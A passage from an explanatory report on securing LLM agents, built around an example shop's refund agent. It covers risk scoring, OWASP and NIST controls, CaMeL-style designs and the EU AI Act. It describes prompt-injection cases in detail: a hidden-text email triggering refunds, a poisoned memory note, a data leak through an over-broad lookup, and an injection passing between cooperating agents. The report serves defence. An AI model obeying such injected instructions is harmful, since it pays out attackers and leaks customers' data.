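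These scores are expert ratings of a design, not measured attack rates. A fall from 9 to 3 means that likelihood dropped from High to Low on a three-point scale while impact stayed High. It does not mean that two-thirds of the risk is gone. The lowest possible score for a High-impact harm is 3.

The corrupted bookings show how much a scoring rule can matter. Van hamme and colleagues rated accidental damage to the database as Moderate and deliberate damage as High. Their method gives each harm the highest impact rating from any source, so this harm was rated High. With the Moderate rating, the scores would have been 4 before the change and 2 after it. With the read-only login, the agent could also no longer cancel unpaid bookings, the task the developer had given it.

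### Three threats to the shop

The same scales work for the example agent. The attacker in each row is a dishonest customer with little technical ability.

| Threat | Path | Precondition | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund triggered by a hostile email | Hidden text enters the prompt, and the model calls the refund tool for 190 euros | An email account, and an order of the attacker's own if refunds only go back to the card that paid | High | Moderate | 6 |
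| Poisoned note in memory | One email gets the agent to note that future claims need no check, and a later claim relies on the note | The agent saves a customer's claim as fact, and the scaffolding loads it when he writes again | Moderate | Moderate | 4 |
| Over-broad database login | An email asks about someone else's order, and the agent replies with the details | The lookup tool does not check who owns the order, and the attacker knows or guesses its number | High | High | 9 |

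The refund attack takes little skill, so the match between the attacker's ability and the task is High. The chance of success is perhaps Moderate, because the model may not follow the hidden text and the model's own instructions require a real and recent order. MATRA's lookup table combines High and Moderate into High. A single refund would be a Low impact for most shops, but the server never adds refunds up, so losses could continue until somebody noticed. This raises the impact to Moderate.

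The poisoned note can fail in more ways, because the agent has to save the sentence, and in a later conversation the model has to give it more weight than the shop's instructions. But the attack is harder to detect, since the later email can be an ordinary claim with nothing for a filter to find. OWASP describes a worse version, in which an attacker corrupts a refund policy in memory that several customer service agents share. The shop keeps a separate file for each customer, so a bad note should affect only the attacker's own claims, unless he can forge another customer's address and write to her file.

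A broad login is a weakness, and it becomes a threat when an attacker has a path to exploit it. Here the path may not involve prompt injection. The attacker could write, "I'm using my work address today, where is order 1002 going?", and a helpful model might tell him. The impact is High because regulators may get involved, which is the reason Van hamme and colleagues give for leaked customer records. The shop also cannot take back an email.

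The leak therefore outranks the refund, although the shop's one hard limit applies to refunds. This ranking depends on what an order record contains. If the lookup tool returned only a delivery status, the leak's impact might be Moderate and the two threats would tie at 6. After ranking the threats, the shop would choose a treatment for each: add a control, remove the feature, insure against the loss or accept it.

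### Would another team find the same threats?

Tuma and colleagues gave two teams of industry experts, seven people in all, the same design for updating a vehicle's software from a phone. One team used ordinary STRIDE and found 12 correct threats. The other used a variant that starts with the most valuable assets and found 13. Only six threats were on both lists, so the teams found 19 in total and each missed about a third of them. The threats the STRIDE team missed included four of the eight high-priority ones that the other team found.

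A method ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. If the teams had searched independently and every threat had been equally easy to find, the expected total would be 12 × 13 / 6 = 26, leaving seven that neither team found. Neither assumption really holds, because some threats are much more obvious than others and the asset-based variant deliberately skips some low-priority ones. The number is only an illustration, but two competent teams can clearly produce incomplete lists.

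The experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) suggests that the people could matter. In the original experiment, teams that went through the diagram element by element were more productive and precise than those that went interaction by interaction. The replication, with a new group of students, found the reverse.

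No equivalent study with two teams and one LLM agent seems to exist. The closest work, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), compares methods rather than teams. It applied three methods designed for AI to a company's system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports. The methods found different threats, and coverage was weak for supply chains and for problems that involve human behaviour. The study scored coverage against OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, so failing to find a threat outside that list could not count as a miss.

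An auditor should therefore not treat a threat model as proof that a team considered everything. The shop could ask two people to build separate threat models and compare them before merging. This would take a few days, and a small overlap between the two would suggest that more threats remain to be found.

### Rating an attack written in ordinary language

Likelihood ratings for conventional software depend partly on how much skill an attack takes. Anyone who can write an email can attempt a prompt injection, so skill hardly distinguishes one attacker from another. The attacker can also easily try again with different words. If one email in a hundred succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success. A defence that fails one per cent of the time in testing would therefore not protect the shop from a patient attacker.

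The independence assumption is doubtful, because 100 versions of one ineffective attack may all fail while a single new attack may work every time. A test shows how the agent handled the wordings the tester thought of, but an attacker can choose others.

Scores also depend on assumptions about the attacker's access. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, uses CVSS, a standard severity score for software flaws. Its score for an attack that wastes a model's tokens rose when the privileges the attacker was assumed to need changed from high to none. The shop's mailbox accepts email from anyone, so a rating that assumed only verified customers could write in would be too low.

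Some threats have hardly any public test data. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorted attacks from 932 papers into 507 types and compared them with six public benchmarks. None of the benchmarks covered any of the 27 types that disrupt a service. A team rating denial of service against its agent therefore relies mostly on judgement. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that results from red-teaming and operating logs could improve such ratings.

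Until the shop has such data for its own agent, it is safer to rate injection as High in every attack tree and focus on what an attacker could do next. The OpenClaw scores support this approach, because every reduction came from limiting the agent's actions rather than from making the model harder to fool.

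## The controls that community guidance recommends

OWASP's 2026 guidance also focuses on limiting what an agent can do. In OWASP's September 2026 announcement, Steve Wilson recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls on what a system can access, decide and do.

The OWASP AI Exchange catalogues such controls. Its page *2. Input threats* arranges the defences against prompt injection in seven layers and names a flaw in six of them. The first two layers are training the model and filtering its input and output. Beyond those, the page advises teams to assume that some injections will get through and to limit the "blast radius", the harm a successful injection can do. The GenAI Security Project has a separate guide for developers, Securing Agentic Applications. Its first version came out in July 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches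 Agentic AI Security Guidance*.

Some of the recommended controls run as ordinary code and block a defined action every time, if the code is correct. Others need a model or a person to recognise an attack, so they only make it less likely to succeed.

### Filtering input and output

A filter examines text entering or leaving the model. OWASP recommends converting characters to a standard form and removing invisible ones, including white text on a white background. Detection software can then look for wording that resembles an attack. A second model can check whether the agent's output still fits its job. OWASP's *1. General controls* gives the example of a recipe app that tries to send emails.

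Removing hidden text would stop the white-text email to the shop, but the attacker could send the same instruction in black text. OWASP warns that a defence that does well against a fixed set of example attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 emails a month, 20 of them malicious, and its filter catches 90% of the malicious ones but also flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It would stop 18 attacks, miss two, and delay about 100 legitimate emails. About 85% of the flagged emails would be harmless, so whoever checks them would soon expect each one to be harmless.

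### Limiting tools, permissions and autonomy

Least privilege limits what an agent can access. Least agency, a principle from OWASP's Top 10 for agents, also limits what the agent may do with that access without asking anyone. The reference page *Least Agency Principle* defines it as granting only the autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. OWASP describes four levels of autonomy that a team can assign to each action: the agent acts alone, a person is notified and can cancel, a person must approve, or only a person can start the action. The shop lets its agent issue small refunds alone but requires a person to approve large ones.

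OWASP recommends enforcing these rules outside the model, because prompt injection can override any instruction written in a prompt. Software between the agent and its tools should check every call and refuse any that the rules do not explicitly allow. If that software fails, the call should not go through.

The shop's most urgent change is to the order lookup, which scored highest in its threat model. The MCP server could be restricted to returning orders that belong to the address that sent the email. The model might still request a stranger's order, but the server would reject the request. An attacker could get around this by forging the address. For a similar customer service chatbot, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring the customer to log in before the agent takes an action. Honest customers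 would then have to do more work, and someone writing from a work address would no longer get a quick answer.

The refund limit also needs to cover several refunds together. OWASP recommends keeping a ledger of the agent's actions during a session, so that the rules can stop a series of individually permitted steps that add up to a violation. A ledger for each session would not be enough, because an attacker could send eleven separate emails. The shop could cap automatic refunds at 200 euros per customer per month and 2,000 euros per day in total. It could then lose no more than 2,000 euros a day in refunds without employee approval, regardless of what the emails contained. However, the caps would make many honest customers wait for their refunds if the courier lost a van full of parcels.

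These limits do not stop misuse within the rules. For example, a 190-euro refund to a customer who lied about a lost parcel passes every check. Tight permissions can also make legitimate tasks fail, which gives users and administrators a reason to grant more than the agent needs. NHIMG, a site about machine identities, suggests removing permissions in a test environment and checking whether the agent can still do its job. If it can, the shop can remove them permanently.

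OWASP also suggests disabling the tools that write or send data as soon as untrusted content enters the prompt. Like the similar rule that David C cites, this would leave the example agent able to do almost nothing, because every task starts with a stranger's email. The shop needs a design in which the model that reads the email cannot authorize payments.

### Separating instructions from data by design

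Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The group accepts some loss of flexibility because it thinks general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | Cost |
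|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a wrong action from the list | The agent refuses requests that the developers did not foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email | The agent cannot choose its next step from what it finds |
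| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about its own document | Only some tasks divide up this way |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and calls tools; a quarantined model without tools reads the data | Tamper with the quarantined model's output | The planning model cannot see the text it is working with |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the data | Alter the data that the program handles | The program must anticipate every case |
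| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the query that the system made from the message | The answer ignores anything the query left out |

The shop handles the same kind of request all day, so its developers could write the program themselves and use a quarantined model only to read the email:

```
email = read_email()
claim = quarantined_model(email)   # order number, reason from a list
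order = look_up_order(claim.order_number)

if (order.customer == email.sender
        and order.age_in_days <= 30
        and not order.refunded
        and claim.reason == "not delivered"):
    issue_refund(order.id, order.price)
```

The model can return only an order number and one of a few reasons. Code checks that the order is real, recent and not already refunded, and the server still holds refunds above 200 euros for approval. An injection could make the model report "not delivered" for a parcel that arrived, but a dishonest customer could get the same result by lying, so hidden instructions give an attacker no advantage over lying. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that collects invoices, which at worst would count a malicious file as an invoice.

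This program would pass some problems to employees, such as a complaint about two orders or one that fits none of the listed reasons. The notes would also have to become fixed fields, because free text copied from an email could carry an injection into a later conversation. If a model writes the reply, it should receive the program's result and not the original email, so replies would be less personal.

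Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications in this way, from booking assistants to medical chatbots. They determined by reasoning which attacks each design blocks, but did not measure how many tasks the agents would still complete.

### CaMeL and its successors

Developers cannot write the program in advance when every request is different. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in 2025, a privileged model writes the program for each request. That model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools but never the data the tools return, which a quarantined model reads. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.

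Before each tool call, the interpreter can apply a security policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as short Python functions that inspect the call and its arguments, then allow or deny the call and give a reason. For example, a policy could block an email containing private data if the recipient has no right to read that data.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot add a new action to the program. The data can still determine which existing branch runs and, without a suitable policy, change what an action contains. The guarantee also holds only if the user is honest, because the privileged model treats the user's request as trusted. The example agent must therefore take its request from the shop and treat the customer's email as data.

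Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Over 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. AssetOpsBench has longer chains of work, which may explain part of the difference. CaMeL also has to plan how to process a tool's output before seeing it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

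CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In one experiment, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records, an orchestrator had them summarised, and a third agent sent the message. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the records to an outside address. This instruction did not affect the first two agents' programs, but the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and added the email.

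Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. In any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, at least one user request will let that data influence another agent's plan. The proof assumes that an agent can pass one tool's output to another tool or agent, which most useful agents can do. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed in practice.

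Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It was tested on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model in each setting.

| Setting | Average attack success, five models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | 36.1% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
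| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered average task success by another 3.2 points, which is within the margin of error. These experiments used no data policies, so they are better evidence about attacks that add an action than about attacks that alter a planned one.

On this benchmark, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL only made the model less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because stronger attacks that adapt to their target succeeded against every frontier model in a large red-teaming exercise. With such a model, CaMeL can improve security only by stopping attacks that the benchmark leaves out.

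*CaMeLoT* criticises the original policies as "temporally local", meaning they judge one call at a time. The shop's refund limit has the same flaw. *CaMeLoT* proposes using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to check a plan before it runs.

### Human approval

Under OWASP's Agentic Rule of Two, a session should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or data, and change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. The example agent does all three, so the shop breaks the rule whenever the agent pays a small refund by itself. To follow the rule, the shop would have to check every refund and reply, which would remove most of the agent's benefit.

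Code can guarantee that an agent doesn't act without approval. OWASP recommends an approval token that links the approver to the exact action and expires after a set time. If an employee approves a refund of 250 euros and the agent then requests 900, the server rejects the request. But code can't ensure that the employee thought about the request before approving it, and people who receive many harmless requests start to approve them by habit.

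This objection is plausible, but these sources offer only indirect evidence for it. OWASP lists approval fatigue as a limitation without giving any approval rates. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on mental fatigue, app privacy notifications and people's reliance on algorithms. None of this measures how often people approve an agent's harmful actions.

Approval rates would not show whether employees review requests carefully. If an employee handles 1,000 refunds a month and one is fraudulent, approving all of them without looking would be correct 99.9% of the time. OWASP suggests flagging sessions with unusually high approval rates, but this reveals little if employees already approve requests out of habit. Its advice to test reviewers under adversarial conditions is better. The shop could add 20 fraudulent test requests over several months and count how many its employees reject.

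OWASP answers the objection mainly by recommending fewer approval requests, with approval saved for high-risk actions and minor ones grouped together. It also recommends showing reviewers an action's likely impact and whether they can undo it, and removing any urgent language the agent wrote. The shop should show the order record and the customer's email next to the agent's summary, which an injection could have shaped. Even then, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a careful reviewer could miss data hidden in non-printing characters.

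Even when they receive fewer requests, people who only confirm an automated system's decisions can lose their understanding of the task. OWASP compares this risk to the one drivers face in self-driving cars. Employees who still handle some complaints from start to finish would be better prepared to recognise a suspicious refund. Handling those complaints takes staff time, but poor refund reviews take up time too.

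### Isolation, logs and stopping the agent

Isolation runs an agent's code in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files, commands and the network. The sandbox reliably blocks what it is set up to block, unless it has a flaw. Developers may also have to replace familiar tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the standard "find" command can run code on the files it finds, so a safer substitute would only search for files.

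How much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the agent's job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a sandbox would not make a database analysis agent less useful, although data could still leak through its answers. They expect a programming agent to become much less useful if it can use only trusted documentation and code. The example agent has no tool for running code, so the shop would gain most from isolating the software that opens attachments.

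Logs and alarms work after the agent has started to act. OWASP recommends records that nobody can alter unnoticed, a way to restore an earlier state, and a kill switch that the agent cannot control. Repeated refusals by the permission system also warrant an alarm, because they can mean that someone has compromised the agent. The shop could revoke the payment key after an unusual run of refunds and delete the notes written since the attack began. The drawbacks include false alarms that stop the service and logs full of customer data that the shop has to protect.

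### The Agent Control Standard

Rules and logs usually have to be rebuilt for each agent platform. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), which its developers donated to OWASP in 2026, is meant to make them portable. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how platforms expose "hooks" and how safety policies work through them. A hook is a point where the platform hands the agent's next step to outside software before carrying it out. That software, called the Guardian Agent, can block or change the step. The agent it checks is called the Observed Agent.

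In the shop, a hook before each refund could send the amount and order number to a policy that adds up earlier refunds. If the shop later changed platforms, it could keep the policy. The policy would block excess refunds with certainty if it were ordinary code and every refund passed through the hook. A guardian that uses a language model to judge the request could itself be fooled.

The second part of ACS is event tracing. Pillar Security, a vendor and founding contributor, says version 0.1.0 records every agent decision in two existing formats, OpenTelemetry for software monitoring and OCSF for security events. Security teams can read these records with tools they already have.

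The third part is an agent bill of materials, a list of the agent's components that is updated as the agent changes. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM*, part of its Agent Observability Standard, describes a list that records the models and tools, who made them, their versions and settings, and the outside services and data they use. An auditor could use it to check whether the agent that produced January's log had the same model and tools as the one running in June.

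ACS version 0.1 is an early foundation. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* reproduces the launch announcement, which lists the enforcement architecture, the tracing conventions and the bill of materials as current work, so early adopters should expect changes. ACS also leaves the choice of rules to the organisation, so a shop could connect every hook correctly and still set its refund limit too high.

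Microsoft has an Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so a contract or audit report that mentions "ACS" should give the full name and version. Microsoft argues that access rules need to account for what an agent has already done. A credential for posting to Slack, for example, may be harmless until the agent reads a confidential document. A policy written for either system would have to take that history into account.

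## Government catalogues, overlays and legal requirements

The controls that OWASP recommends are voluntary, and so is most of what governments have published about agents in particular, some of which is still in draft. More general government documents can be legally binding. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to their information systems, and from December 2027 the EU's AI Act will impose security duties on providers of certain AI systems.

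### How SP 800-53 works

SP 800-53 sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, IA for identification and authentication, and SI for system and information integrity. Each control has a statement of what the organisation must do and a discussion that explains it but adds no requirements. Many controls also have enhancements, which add to the basic control and are numbered in brackets. For example, SI-4 requires an organisation to monitor its system, and SI-4(2) adds automated tools that analyse events in near real time.

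No system needs every control. An agency first rates the harm that would result from losing each of the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The highest of the three ratings determines whether the agency starts from the low, moderate or high baseline. These baselines are ready-made selections of controls in a companion document, SP 800-53B. The example agent would probably count as moderate. The shop's threat model rated a leak of order data High, but on the government scale "high" means severe or catastrophic harm.

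The agency then tailors the baseline. It can drop controls that don't apply or substitute equivalents, and it sets any values left open. RA-5, for instance, requires vulnerability scans at a frequency the organisation chooses. In a draft for AI systems, NIST (2026) suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that depend on the risk. With that value, a new model version would trigger a new scan of the shop's agent. An overlay does this tailoring once for a whole class of systems.

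Federal law and a mandatory standard, FIPS 200, make SP 800-53 binding on agencies. A company that runs a system for an agency may have to follow SP 800-53 under its contract. SP 800-53 is voluntary for the shop.

### Least privilege and service identity

AC-6 is one of two controls that matter especially for agents. It requires least privilege, "allowing only authorized accesses for users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" that are "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". An agent is a process acting on somebody's behalf, so the wording already covers it.

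To apply AC-6, somebody has to know the tasks in advance and work out what access each one needs. This is feasible for a payroll program but harder for an agent that chooses its own steps. *NCCoE's Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization (2026)*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, raises the question of how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. The example agent is an easy case because it has five tools and one job, but a general assistant such as OpenClaw might need any of its tools for the next request.

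AC-6 also rests on the assumption that a process acts for its intended user. After reading a hostile email, the example agent may act for the sender instead. One enhancement, AC-6(10), comes close to addressing this problem by requiring the organisation to prevent non-privileged users from executing privileged functions. But an assessor who examined the shop's accounts would find that the customer has no account and that the agent's account is authorised to issue refunds. The assessor would see no problem with either finding, although the attacker could still get 190 euros.

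IA-9 covers communication between programs. The organisation must "uniquely identify and authenticate" the services and applications it has named "before establishing communications with devices, users, or other services or applications". In the shop, the scaffolding and the MCP server could check each other's digital certificates before exchanging data. This would keep out a counterfeit server with poisoned tool descriptions, and in a group of agents it would make forged messages much harder to send. These checks would not stop the white-text email, because the refund request would come from the genuine agent. The shop also needs to know whose text influenced the agent's request.

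An organisation can also comply with SP 800-53 without applying IA-9 to its agent. AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines, but IA-9 is in no baseline, so it applies only if the organisation or an overlay adds it. Even then, the organisation decides which services it covers.

### The overlay project, from COSAiS to COSIS

NIST intends its AI overlays to settle such choices. In August 2025, NIST (2025) published the concept paper and opened a Slack channel where anyone could comment and contribute. The paper proposed five use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

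An annotated outline followed in January 2026. It covers predictive AI (models that forecast or classify, such as one that scores job applicants) and lists five planned reports. NISTIR 8605 will explain the method, 8605A will cover predictive AI, 8605B generative AI and 8605C developers. The last, 8605D, will cover both single agents and groups of agents.

NIST planned to issue drafts of the first two reports by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. NIST's project page, updated on 20 October 2026, included no announcement of either draft or of a draft overlay for agents. The schedule therefore appears to have slipped, and companies that need an official agent overlay cannot count on a final one before late 2027.

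The October update also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), as the September executive order required. NIST left earlier documents unchanged, so both names will stay in use. "SI" was already this catalogue's code for the system and information integrity family, so "SI controls" could now mean either that family or controls for AI.

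The outline is the best available indication of what an agent overlay might look like. NIST starts with a taxonomy of attacks on AI and maps the attacks to SP 800-53 controls. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have and tailors the selection to the use case. NIST assumes the organisation has a working security programme and has implemented the moderate baseline, so a small organisation that has done neither could not use the overlay as a self-contained checklist.

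The outline gives eleven controls and enhancements as worked examples, six of which go beyond the moderate baseline. NIST adds to the discussion section of all eleven and suggests a value for one, the scanning frequency in RA-5, but it does not change any of the requirements. In the AC-6 discussion, for example, NIST now includes AI agents among the "non-human identities" that need least privilege, and advises organisations to consider unique identities for services instead of shared ones. An organisation could ignore this advice and still meet AC-6 as written. NIST calls the examples illustrative and invites proposals for new controls, so the final overlays may go further.

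The outline includes neither IA-9 nor any other control from the identification and authentication family, either in its eleven examples or in its long list of further candidates. That may be reasonable for a model that only predicts machine failures, but it would be a serious omission in a volume on agents.

Another entry would be risky to apply to agents. For SI-3(8), which concerns unauthorised commands, the outline advises checking incoming data for system-level commands, much as software detects SQL injection, the database attack that David C contrasts with prompt injection. This could work for a predictive model that reads sensor data, but in the example agent, a scan for commands would not flag a polite request for a refund.

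A better candidate is SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The shop has to accept email from unknown senders, but it can restrict what passes from the email to the payment code. The quarantined model, which returns only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, would be one way to implement the "approved formats" part. An agent overlay that explained this would help assessors and developers agree on what the control means for an LLM.

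The overlays will be optional. NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" of their suggestions as they find relevant. An agency's duty to apply SP 800-53 itself doesn't change.

### Ten tenets for agent identity

NIST has moved faster on identity. The NCCoE concept paper of February 2026 drew more than 600 responses. These helped shape *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems (Booth, 2026)*, a blog post of 27 October that sets out ten principles for both companies' own agents and agents that consumers use.

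Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* groups the principles into a few broad ideas and reports that NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an earlier post in the same series, helps show where the gaps are. The table combines the two sources and applies them to the shop.

| Idea behind the tenets | In the example agent | State of the standards in August 2026 |
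|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it | Records show that the agent issued a refund, and for which department | Usable inside a company; early work for agents that consumers bring |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | The agent gets permission for one refund, which expires within minutes | Usable now for short-lived, narrow permissions; still developing for chains of agents |
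| What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | Code applies the refund rules whatever the model requests | A common interface to outside policy software exists |
| People step in when the stakes rise | An employee approves refunds above 200 euros | Possibly no standard; vendors are working out good practice |
| The agent cannot alter the record of its actions | The log sits where the agent has no right to write | Not discussed in the August post |

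The largest gap concerns agents that act for consumers. If a customer gives an AI assistant her shop password, the shop sees an ordinary login and may be unable to tell whether she or her software is asking for a refund. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

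Much of the technology needed within a company already exists. The shop's payment key is the kind of credential NIST warns against, a fixed string that lets anyone who obtains it refund any order. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, would let the shop replace the key with short-lived tokens. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can limit a token to a specific action, such as refunding 190 euros on order 1002. Another, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties the token to a secret that the agent holds, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it. The payment company would also have to support these features.

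Tokens move some of the risk to the cryptographic keys that sign them. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. NIST IR 8587, the guidance the article reports on, covers how to protect those keys, how long tokens should last and how to revoke them. NIST finalised it in September 2026 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect civilian networks.

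Even a perfectly protected token may be one the agent should not have requested. An agent manipulated by a hostile email would request a valid token under its real name. According to Biometric Update, NIST's answer to such "confused deputy" attacks is to combine explicit delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. In the shop, the software that issues tokens could refuse unless the order belonged to the sender and the courier had not yet delivered it. This rule would provide most of the protection, and the token would prevent anyone from reusing the permission for another order.

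NIST also provides some evidence for the worry about approval fatigue. Attackers who have stolen a password sometimes send the victim repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve". NIST expects people to develop the same habit if agents ask for approval too often. The evidence comes from logins, but approving an agent's request is similar enough to make the worry more credible.

The tenets are voluntary design principles. The NCCoE will use them in demonstrations with commercial products and then publish a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series with example architectures and build instructions. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* mentions one such demonstration, in software development and operations, which the centre outlined in September. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a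 rolling basis. Until the guide appears, an auditor can ask how a company addresses each tenet but has no official example to compare the answer with.

### Broader frameworks and joint advice

Two other NIST documents are more general. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers questions that control catalogues tend to omit, such as who in the shop decided that a loss of 200 euros per refund was acceptable and who reviews that decision. The framework is voluntary and does not prescribe specific technical safeguards.

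The Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI, IR 8596, is also voluntary and identifies which of NIST's general security outcomes deserve priority where AI is involved. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a workshop on it in January 2026, for which it also prepared the overlay outline. The shop would use the profile to identify what to achieve, such as limiting and reviewing access, and SP 800-53 to find the controls for doing it.

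The security agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued guidance specifically for agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It has 30 pages and more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, which dates it to 1 May 2026. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists the guidance's five risk categories as privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

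The agencies are more cautious than OWASP about whether to use an agent at all. They recommend giving agents no broad access to sensitive data and, ideally, only low-risk tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. The example agent fits this advice poorly, since it can read every customer's orders and pay out money. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes their suggestion that organisations consider other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. For the shop, that could mean a web form for missing parcels, where customers log in and pick an order, and ordinary code checks its delivery status. A form can't answer every complaint, but it would handle a common one without exposing a language model to a stranger's text.

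The agencies also warn that "governance mechanisms designed for human actors do not always translate effectively" to agents. The same difficulty arises with AC-6, whose wording covers agents, but checking accounts does not show whose instructions an agent follows. The guidance has no legal force of its own, and neither do the ten practices for responding to incidents with rogue agents that NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency issued in October. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes those practices as voluntary.

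### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding but applies only to high-risk systems, which must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. High-risk systems include AI used for certain purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and some biometric identification, and AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name.

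The article's security paragraph requires systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must address several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Measures can prevent, detect or respond to these attacks, or limit their effects.

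The list does not name prompt injection. The general duty would still seem to cover a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the applicant, because the applicant may submit a CV but has no authority to instruct the system. What counts as "appropriate" protection is less clear. Article 15 can hardly require immunity if developers can never fully prevent injection. A sensible reading would give weight to limits on what the system can do after an injection succeeds, such as a rule that it cannot reject or hire anyone without a human decision.

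A harmonised standard is meant to make the duty more concrete. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing one on cybersecurity for AI systems, numbered prEN 18282. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may use another method, but they must then show that it is adequate. The OWASP AI Exchange contributes text to EU standards, so advice written by volunteers can become part of a standard that carries this presumption.

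The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers that breach their duties can then be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the limit is the higher figure.

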